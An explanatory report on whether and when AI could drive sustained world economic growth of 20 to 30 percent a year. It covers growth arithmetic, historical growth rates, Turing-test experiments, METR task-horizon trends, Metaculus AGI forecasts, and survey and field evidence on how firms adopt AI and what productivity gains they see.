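# When AI could drive sustained economic growth of 20 to 30 percent a year

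## What 20 to 30 percent growth means

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. The world economy currently grows by about 3 percent a year, and its fastest sustained growth on record, between 1950 and 1973, was just under 5 percent a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI), if it did most of the work people now do, could raise growth to 20 or 30 percent a year and keep it there for several years. Others think single-digit growth is far more likely. When such growth could begin depends on a series of earlier developments: AI systems become able to do paid work, firms adopt them, machines replace labour on a large scale, AI begins to speed up research, and no scarce resource or slow task limits growth. The date also depends on how the event is defined, and authors often use the same words to mean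 different things.

### Output, inputs and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf of bread counts once, as part of the loaf. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Rising prices can increase the money value of output even when the quantity stays the same, so statisticians recompute each year's output at one year's prices and call the result real GDP. Comparisons between countries also need a correction for living costs. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) makes both corrections by stating output in "international dollars", a hypothetical currency that buys the same basket of goods in every country and every year.

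Growth per person is roughly total growth minus population growth. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates underlie most long-run series, put world growth between 1973 and 2001 at 3.05 percent a year in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). Population grew by 1.62 percent a year and output per person by 1.41 percent.

To explain where growth comes from, economists relate output to inputs through a production function. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a common one:

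Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. One percent more labour raises output by about 0.7 percent, and one percent more capital raises it by about 0.3 percent. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined and the usual measure of technology. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth that labour and capital don't account for.

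If firms hire until the last worker adds just as much as he or she costs, the exponent of 0.7 is also the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. AI could raise A by improving technology, and it could change the roles of L and K by doing the work of people.

### Growth rates and levels

An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^n times as large after n years, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3 percent growth, 3.8 years at 20 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Over a decade, output grows 1.3-fold at 3 percent, 6.2-fold at 20 percent and 13.8-fold at 30 percent. If two economies start at the same size, the one growing at 30 percent is therefore more than twice as large after ten years as the one growing at 20 percent.

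People have poor intuition for differences between growth rates. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) recommends first estimating how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich, which already seems like a lot, requires average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Because growth would have to build up gradually from today's rate, it would need to exceed these averages towards the end of the period.

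An economy growing 20 percent a year would be 15 times as large after 15 years, and one growing 30 percent a year would be 51 times as large. By Maddison's figures, world output rose about 53-fold between 1820 and 2001. Fifteen years of growth at 30 percent would therefore multiply output by nearly as much as the whole industrial era did.

### The historical record

Maddison estimated the following average growth rates, in percent a year:

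| Period | World GDP | World GDP per person | US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.82 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.41 | 1.86 |

His estimates of output in individual years imply growth of about 0.08 percent a year from the year 1 to 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, and 3 percent from 1913 to 2001. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at a similar 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

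The early rows are less reliable than the late ones. Maddison warned that the figures before 1820 are less well documented and more conjectural. For the year 1, he entered an income of exactly 400 or 450 dollars a head for every region except Africa, and these figures look more like assumptions about bare subsistence than measurements. There is little doubt that growth was very slow before 1700, but it is less certain whether the rate in a given century was 0.05 or 0.15 percent. That difference matters when dividing a modern growth rate by an ancient one.

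The part of world growth most relevant to AI is growth at the technological frontier, in economies whose firms already use the most productive methods known. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that frontier income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration and perhaps some recent slowing. Electrification, the car and the computer all arrived during that time, but none of them permanently raised the frontier growth rate.

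Single countries have grown much faster. Japan's output rose by 9.29 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, which made the economy nearly eight times as large in 23 years, and China's rose by 6.72 percent a year between 1973 and 2001. Both countries started far behind the United States. By Maddison's figures, Japanese income per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950, and Chinese income per person was a twentieth of it in 1973. Such a country can buy machines and copy methods invented elsewhere, build its first motorways and steelworks, which each add a great deal to output, and move farm workers into factories. These gains shrink as the gap closes. Japan had reached about two thirds of the American level by 1973, and its growth averaged 2.71 percent a year over the next 28 years.

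Unlike Japan, the world as a whole has no richer economies to catch up with, so the technology behind 20 percent annual growth in gross world product would have to be new. That growth would also be more than twice Japan's rate, on a far larger scale. Japan showed that a large economy can build factories, housing and power stations fast enough to sustain 9 percent annual growth for two decades, but there is no comparable example for 20 percent.

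### Where the threshold comes from

The range of 20 to 30 percent comes from a definition of "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later reported that most people who saw this wording misunderstood it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, put a number on the term in a 2020 report forecasting when such AI would arrive. She reasoned that world growth rose from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1 percent after it. Another tenfold increase, starting from 2 to 3 percent, would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent. Her definition covers software that would cause such an acceleration if people used it wherever it was profitable. If they did, the world economy would more than double within four years of the software's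 arrival.

Maddison's estimates fit the tenfold figure if one compares the long-run average growth rate before 1700 (0.08 percent) with the rate from 1820 to 1870 (0.93 percent). The multiple depends on which periods are compared. Growth rose only about fourfold between 1700–1820 and 1870–1913, and a fourfold rise from 3 percent would put the threshold at 12 percent. The threshold is therefore a convention based on a reasonable historical analogy, and it does not mark a point at which the economy would begin to work differently.

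Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30 percent a year. Most later authors have kept his figure, and 20 percent serves as a lower threshold. He also noted that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, which makes 30 percent look like a natural next step. This reading assumes that growth has tended to accelerate throughout history. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines this claim, which it calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. Most research on the very long run instead describes one structural change around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after. Davidson concedes that the ancient data are too uncertain to settle the matter, and that even the visible rise between 1500 and 1900 could be a single slow step. Someone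 who accepts the single-step account can still use his 30 percent threshold but has less reason to expect the world to reach it.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth more strictly, as real GWP in some year exceeding 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. Using the previous maximum prevents a mere recovery from counting as explosive growth. In October 2026 the IMF expected war to shrink Kuwait's output by 16.7 percent that year, Khaleej Times reported. If Kuwait regained all of that the following year, its economy would grow by 20 percent but only return to its earlier size. Likewise, a world economy that fell by 24 percent and recovered within a year would grow by more than 30 percent and meet the simpler definition, but to meet Erdil and Besiroglu's it would have to exceed 130 percent of its old peak.

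They also define output as what statistical agencies measure, under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies and with new products included. Without a definition like this, a forecaster could claim that explosive growth had happened but statisticians had missed it.

### How the wording moves the date

Even with the threshold fixed, a forecast can shift by many years depending on three choices that authors often leave unstated.

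Fast growth in one leading economy would not immediately produce equally fast growth in gross world product. The United States produced 21 percent of world output in 2001, by Maddison's estimate. If AI raised American growth to 30 percent while every other country stayed at 3, the world economy would at first grow by just under 9 percent a year. World growth would take about eight years to reach 20 percent, as the American share of output rose, and would never quite reach 30. Eight years is probably too long, because in practice other countries would also adopt the technology or sell to the country that had it. Forecasts for a single country therefore need to be read separately from forecasts for the world. Moll and Imas, for instance, have bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would lose if growth reached 15 percent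 in just one of those years, even if the world economy never came close to sustained growth of 20 percent.

How long growth lasts matters about as much as how fast it is. A single year of fast enough growth would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's criterion, and one route to explosive growth they consider is a burst of rapid automation that might raise growth only temporarily. Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect, because it raises the growth rate only while it is happening. If GWP grew by 30 percent in one year and then went back to growing at 3 percent, it would be 1.7 times its starting level after ten years, compared with 13.8 times if it grew by 30 percent every year.

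The dates also differ if growth accelerates gradually. Suppose world growth starts at 3 percent and rises by three percentage points every year. It passes 20 percent in the sixth year after the start and reaches 30 percent in the ninth, but it doesn't complete five years at 30 percent or more until the thirteenth. Three forecasters who all expected this path could give dates up to seven years apart if each used a different one of these milestones.

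The most confusing choice is whether a definition refers to actual or possible growth. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra spoke of systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration, and the condition about profitable use in her written definition also makes it about possible growth. But Davidson restated that definition as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at 20 to 30 percent, which readers can easily take to mean actual growth. If software could do most office work at a tenth of the present cost, but licensing rules, long contracts or caution kept firms from using it for ten years, Cotra's date might already have passed while measured growth had hardly changed.

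Statistical agencies publish realised growth, but possible growth must be estimated with a model because nobody can observe an economy in which firms have already taken up every profitable use of a new technology. Forecasting when growth will reach 20 or 30 percent requires an estimate of how long adoption and investment will take, as well as a forecast of when capable AI will arrive. The estimate of adoption and investment time can be wrong even if the technology forecast is right.

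## From passing a conversation test to doing paid work

One of the oldest milestones in AI is building a machine that can pass for human in conversation. AI systems passed an easy version of this test by 2025, a year in which the world economy grew at its usual rate. Harder versions would be better tests of whether a machine can earn money. But a machine that converses flawlessly may still be unable to finish a week's work, and valuable work may not require passing for human at all.

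### Turing's test and his prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, and each tries to pass as the human. Typing hides the machine's body and voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject.

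Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine would therefore fool interrogators at least 30 percent of the time. Turing meant this as a forecast and didn't set a pass mark. Researchers today usually require a machine to fool interrogators about half the time, which means the interrogators do no better than chance.

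He left much else open, including whether the judges should be experts and what they should gain from judging correctly. Those choices greatly affect how hard the test is to pass. In a casual conversation test, an ordinary judge chats by text for a few minutes about whatever comes to mind. In an adversarial conversation test, expert judges have hours to ask questions they expect a machine to get wrong.

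### The 2025 experiment

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the casual version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median game contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

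Three of the four systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each ran with two sets of instructions. The minimal set gave them the aim of convincing the judge and background on the game and recent news. The other set added the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

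The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | All judges | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

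With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced judges it was human more often than the real people did, and LLaMa did about as well as the people. Without it, both models fell below 50 percent overall, although among Prolific participants the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Both would still have beaten the 30 percent Turing predicted, about 25 years later than he expected. The study included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention, since judges guessing at random would have picked it as the human half the time.

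Most earlier experiments used an easier design, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises these short chats, including an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, as a very simple version of Turing's test at which human judges do badly. The three-party design meets part of this criticism because the judge always has a real person for comparison, but it doesn't lengthen the chat. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 19 May 2026, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*. The published version also covers a separate replication in which some conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. A conversation of that length is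 still closer to small talk than to an expert examination.

A study from Université Paris Cité shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Seven language models acted as interrogators, each allowed up to ten questions, according to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026). They identified an AI partner in only 3 of 49 tests when that partner had minimal instructions, and in none when it had a detailed persona. They correctly identified real people in 123 of 140 tests, but they called nearly everyone human, which is possible when there is only one partner to assess. Their failure to detect AI partners is therefore better evidence that the judges were lenient than that the machines were convincing.

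### Does a pass imply economic power?

There is a good argument that a machine that passes a conversation test should also be able to do paid work, because a free conversation can turn to any skill that a person can show in words. A judge could ask the machine to find the error in a contract, explain an odd test result to a patient, or plan a move to a new warehouse. If a machine could answer every such question as well as a capable person, it would have most of the knowledge and reasoning that office work requires. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed, and suggest that models could already take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations.

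The weakness in this argument is that judges can ask about anything but usually test only a few skills. Judges in the 2025 experiment made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The chance of finding a failure depends on how many skills a judge tests. Suppose a machine fails at 5 percent of the skills that conversation can test. A judge who tests four of them at random has a 19 percent chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.95^4), and a judge who tests a hundred has a better than 99 percent chance.

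The persona that worked best shows even more clearly how passing the test differs from doing paid work. Its instructions told the model that it did not have expansive knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to. This made sense for the test, because some of the judges' most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a partner did not know something an AI would know. An employer would want the model to have broad knowledge and use it.

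An adversarial test is much stronger evidence, but there is also a limit to what it can show. The machine only has to match the person in the other chat, who may know nothing about contract law either. A two-hour test also can't include a task that takes a professional two weeks.

Conversely, AI could transform the economy before any system passes a strict conversation test. For decades, experts might still be able to identify an AI system by its speed, its turns of phrase or the range of its knowledge, but none of these would stop a company from using it to design drugs or run a warehouse. Customers use cash machines and websites without mistaking them for people. Failing such a test is therefore poor evidence that fast growth is far away.

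### What a job requires beyond conversation

Most paid work consists of many steps that depend on one another. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and a single uncorrected error ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. In a chat, an AI system that is right 98 percent of the time would seem almost as good as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. But at those rates per step, the first system would complete a 20-step job 67 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. For a 200-step job, the figures would be about 2 percent and 82 percent.

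Real errors tend to cluster in the harder jobs, which leaves more of the easy ones free of error than the formula implies. A worker can also notice a mistake and fix it. If the system with 98 percent accuracy caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy would rise to 99.8 percent per step and its success rate on the 20-step job to 96 percent. Better self-checking can therefore make a system employable even if it makes as many initial mistakes as before. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a similar effect of reliability in training language models. Before 2023, attempts to train them to reason in long chains mostly failed because each step was too unreliable. Once the steps became reliable enough, developers could reward the chains that ended in a correct answer, and the models learned to sustain much longer ones.

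Jobs also depend on knowledge that only insiders have, such as which client needs a phone call before an invoice, or why a colleague wrote an odd piece of code three years ago. People pick up this context over months. A language model starts with what it learned in training and whatever text or stored notes someone supplies with the task. Even for five-minute chats, Jones and Bergen gave the models recent news, the rules of the game, the participants' pay and the current psychology courses. The undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human players, still picked the machine as the human less often than the Prolific participants, for every system tested. Shared local knowledge is one plausible reason. Office work involves far more of this knowledge than a campus chat does, and much of it has never been written down.

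Paid work also often requires actions beyond producing text. An accountant, for example, has to open the ledger, change an entry and send the payment. AI systems do such things through tools, which are software that lets a model run programs, use a browser or edit files. They can already do this well in some fields. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026, AI systems had found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades and had broken into real companies. Acting through tools also makes mistakes more serious, since a user can ignore a bad answer in a chat, but a wrong payment has already left the account.

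A conversation can't test whether a machine can wire a house or lift a patient, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes robotics as lagging behind other AI abilities. If machines did all computer-based work but no physical work, people would still have to do construction, care, farming and much of manufacturing. How much this would limit growth depends on how easily other inputs can substitute for that labour.

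Finally, the machine has to be worth the cost of running it and checking its work. If an attempt costs c, a review costs r, reviewers catch every failure and attempts succeed with probability p, then each usable result costs (c + r) / p on average. For example, a person might charge $400 for a task that an AI system attempts for $20 and gets right half the time. If a review costs $100, each usable result from the AI system costs $240 on average, which is less than the person charges. If a review costs $200, the average rises to $440, and the person is cheaper. Reducing the cost of checking may therefore matter more than reducing the cost of computing. A programmer can run automatic tests on code in seconds, but checking a market analysis may take nearly as long as writing one.

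The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about tenfold every two years, according to 80,000 Hours, which usually makes models cheaper to run as well. But developers have also improved results by having models spend longer on each problem. OpenAI had its o1 model spend 100 times longer than normal on coding problems, and accuracy rose steadily. The best available work can therefore remain expensive even as work of a given quality gets cheaper each year.

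### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tries to capture task length and reliability in one number. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent task horizon is the task length at which a system's predicted success rate is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because AI systems succeed that often only on easier tasks. Both horizons refer to the time a person would need, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

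*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two models that the AI company Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

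80,000 Hours estimates that the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since, which raises its annual growth from 3.3-fold to eightfold. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at the higher standard of 80 percent reliability.

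Few employers would accept success half the time, or even 80 percent of the time, on work they can't easily check. A simple model shows how much shorter tasks must be for a system to complete them more reliably. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. Its 80 percent horizon is then about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about one sixty-ninth. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would manage five-hour tasks at 80 percent and 14-minute tasks at 99 percent. Real systems don't follow this model exactly, but it gives a rough estimate of how long greater reliability would take to reach. Extending the 50 percent horizon from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at the recent pace and two years at the older one. Requiring 99 percent success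 at that length would add six more doublings, or another two years at the recent pace and three and a half at the older one.

It is less clear how much of the economy these figures describe, because the trend covers programming, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours notes that AI is further from human level in most other fields, though it is improving there too. One reason is that developers can automatically reward a model when its code runs or its proof is correct, but have no equally quick way to grade a negotiation or a business plan. Some skill does carry over, as when o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without being trained for it. 80,000 Hours extrapolates the trends to a "digital worker" that could do most computer-based jobs by the early 2030s, but also considers that AI may keep failing at long, ill-defined work and remain a tool. Which of these happens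 will affect when fast growth starts more than another doubling in programming would.

### How the definition of AGI moves the date

Many forecasts skip these details and give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, has two well-known questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and a stricter one for a "general" system. Each question requires a single integrated system to meet all four of its criteria.

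Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives an early wording of the weaker question's criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a prediction market that copies the stricter question's criteria.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
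| Language and knowledge | Score 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to | Average 90 percent on exam questions from many fields |
| Mathematics and programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90 percent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games and physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

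The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, and no program ever won its silver medal, which required fooling the judges in a text conversation. The weaker question describes its four criteria as easy for a typical graduate to meet, while the stricter question requires only that some humans can meet each of its criteria. The stricter question's wording has also changed a little. Manifold's copy requires at least 75 percent in every field of the exam questions as well as the 90 percent average, while a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the average.

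In late October 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. For the stricter question, the median was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The weaker question's range can begin before the forecasts were collected because the official date will be the day someone first publicly described a system that later turns out to qualify, and a forecaster can believe that day has already passed.

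Changing the definition therefore moves the median by a little over three years. A year earlier, the difference was more than five and a half years. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the weaker question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In October 2025, its median was 17 October 2027, while the stricter question's median was June 2033. Over the next twelve months, the median for the weaker question moved by six weeks and the median for the stricter question by more than two and a half years.

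A question with four criteria resolves only when a system has met all of them, so its date depends on the slowest one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that conversation is the hardest criterion of the weaker question because it is the only one with an opponent. For the stricter question, *Forecasting AGI* suggested in early 2025 that robotics would probably be the limit. GPT-4o had already scored 88.7 percent on the exam questions, just short of the required 90. If robotics is the limit, much of the three-year gap comes from the time forecasters allow for a robot to build a model car rather than from the harder conversation test.

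80,000 Hours argues that the stricter definition is both too demanding and too lenient. Its robotics criterion is too demanding for anyone who wants to know when AI could do remote jobs or assist scientists. But it doesn't require long tasks or original scientific work, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. For example, a 16-hour task horizon wouldn't help a system meet the criteria of either question.

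Neither question is about growth. Metaculus asks separately about world growth five years after AGI, and the 35 people who answered gave a median of about 7 percent, far below the lower threshold of 20 percent. The delay between AGI and fast growth also depends on which test it is measured from. Suppose, for illustration, that world growth passes 20 percent at the start of 2040. The delay would be about 15 years from the casual test of 2025, 12 years from the median date for weakly general AI and 9 years from the median date for general AI. If robots still couldn't assemble the model car in 2040, fast growth would have come before "general AI" and the delay would be negative.

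## From capable systems to higher output in firms

An AI system that can do a task raises national output only after firms have bought it, reorganised work around it, produced more with it and sold the result. Each step takes time, and part of the gain can be lost in the process. Firms have bought AI faster than they once bought electric motors, but in 2026 most still reported little or no effect on productivity or profits.

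### From purchase to national output

An insurer might buy a system that can read claim files. At first its clerks summarise files faster, but the claims still wait for the same few adjusters to approve them, so customers are paid no sooner. To settle more claims, the insurer has to redesign the work, for example by letting the system approve small claims and send only the doubtful ones to people. This requires clean records, links to older software, training and a way to catch errors. Spending on the things a firm needs to benefit from a new tool is called complementary investment.

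When AI lets an insurer do the same work with fewer clerks, national output rises only if the insurer sells more policies with the same staff or the clerks it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Even a large gain in one industry can add little to national output. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy raises its output by 30 percent over four years, that adds 0.6 percent to national output, or about 0.15 percent a year.

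### Electrification and computers

The economic historian Paul David described the slow electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's company opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and they passed half only around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine.

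The larger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, often on a single floor. Owners mostly did this when they built new plants, because the old ones were still profitable. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing, which had barely grown in the 1910s, rose by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's station opened.

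Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and nearly half did by 1993. Yet US output per hour grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then rose to nearly 3 percent a year until about 2004, before slowing again. Computers raised productivity only where firms also reorganised workflows, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions, according to research on the period summarised in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

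These histories are better evidence about the delay than about the size of the effect. The computer boom added about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, and growth of 20 percent a year would require an increase more than ten times as large.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, sending each round to 200,000 firms from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the increase to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed. A chart that joins the two series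 therefore shows a surge in AI use that comes from the broader question.

With the broader question, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to a table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The bureau then changed the wording again because a presidential order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first round with the new term, 24.2 percent of firms said yes, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new term caused this rise, but the change in wording makes the trend harder to interpret.

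Growth rates are safer to compare within each version of the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that adoption under the old version grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The 2025–26 figures imply annual growth of about 50 percent, or roughly eight percentage points a year. If adoption continued to rise by eight points a year, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Firms expect steady growth and have become good at predicting it. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

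Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count differently. The Census figure gives a five-person shop the same weight as a bank, and large firms use AI more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting firms by employment raised the measured adoption rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

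How deeply firms use AI matters more for growth than how many use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the adopters in the Census data used AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Goldman Sachs surveyed small firms that had taken part in its training programme and found that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

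### What firms have gained so far

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own, and "scaling" them means using them beyond trials.

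Only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. About 6 percent called the value significant and attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to AI. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. That fits the history of electrification, but successful companies may also find it easier to pay for a redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects. Earnings are also an imperfect measure of output, because output can rise while profits stay flat if competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers.

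When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives directly about productivity, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on it at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected average gains of 1.4 percent in productivity, or less than half a percent a year, and 0.8 percent in output. Executives could be underestimating a technology that improves this quickly, though McKinsey's respondents recently overestimated its effect on their workforces. In 2025, 32 percent of them expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14 percent said it had.

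### Gains lost between code and product

Software development is the best place to see where gains from AI are lost, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. He et al. followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before it is added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

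Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with use. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate a total gain of 1.46-fold. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company also had favourable conditions, so the result is closer to an upper bound than an average.

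Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly fall. But slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain, might not show up yet. The study also doesn't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

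*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures output closer to the finished product. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of AI tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

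| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

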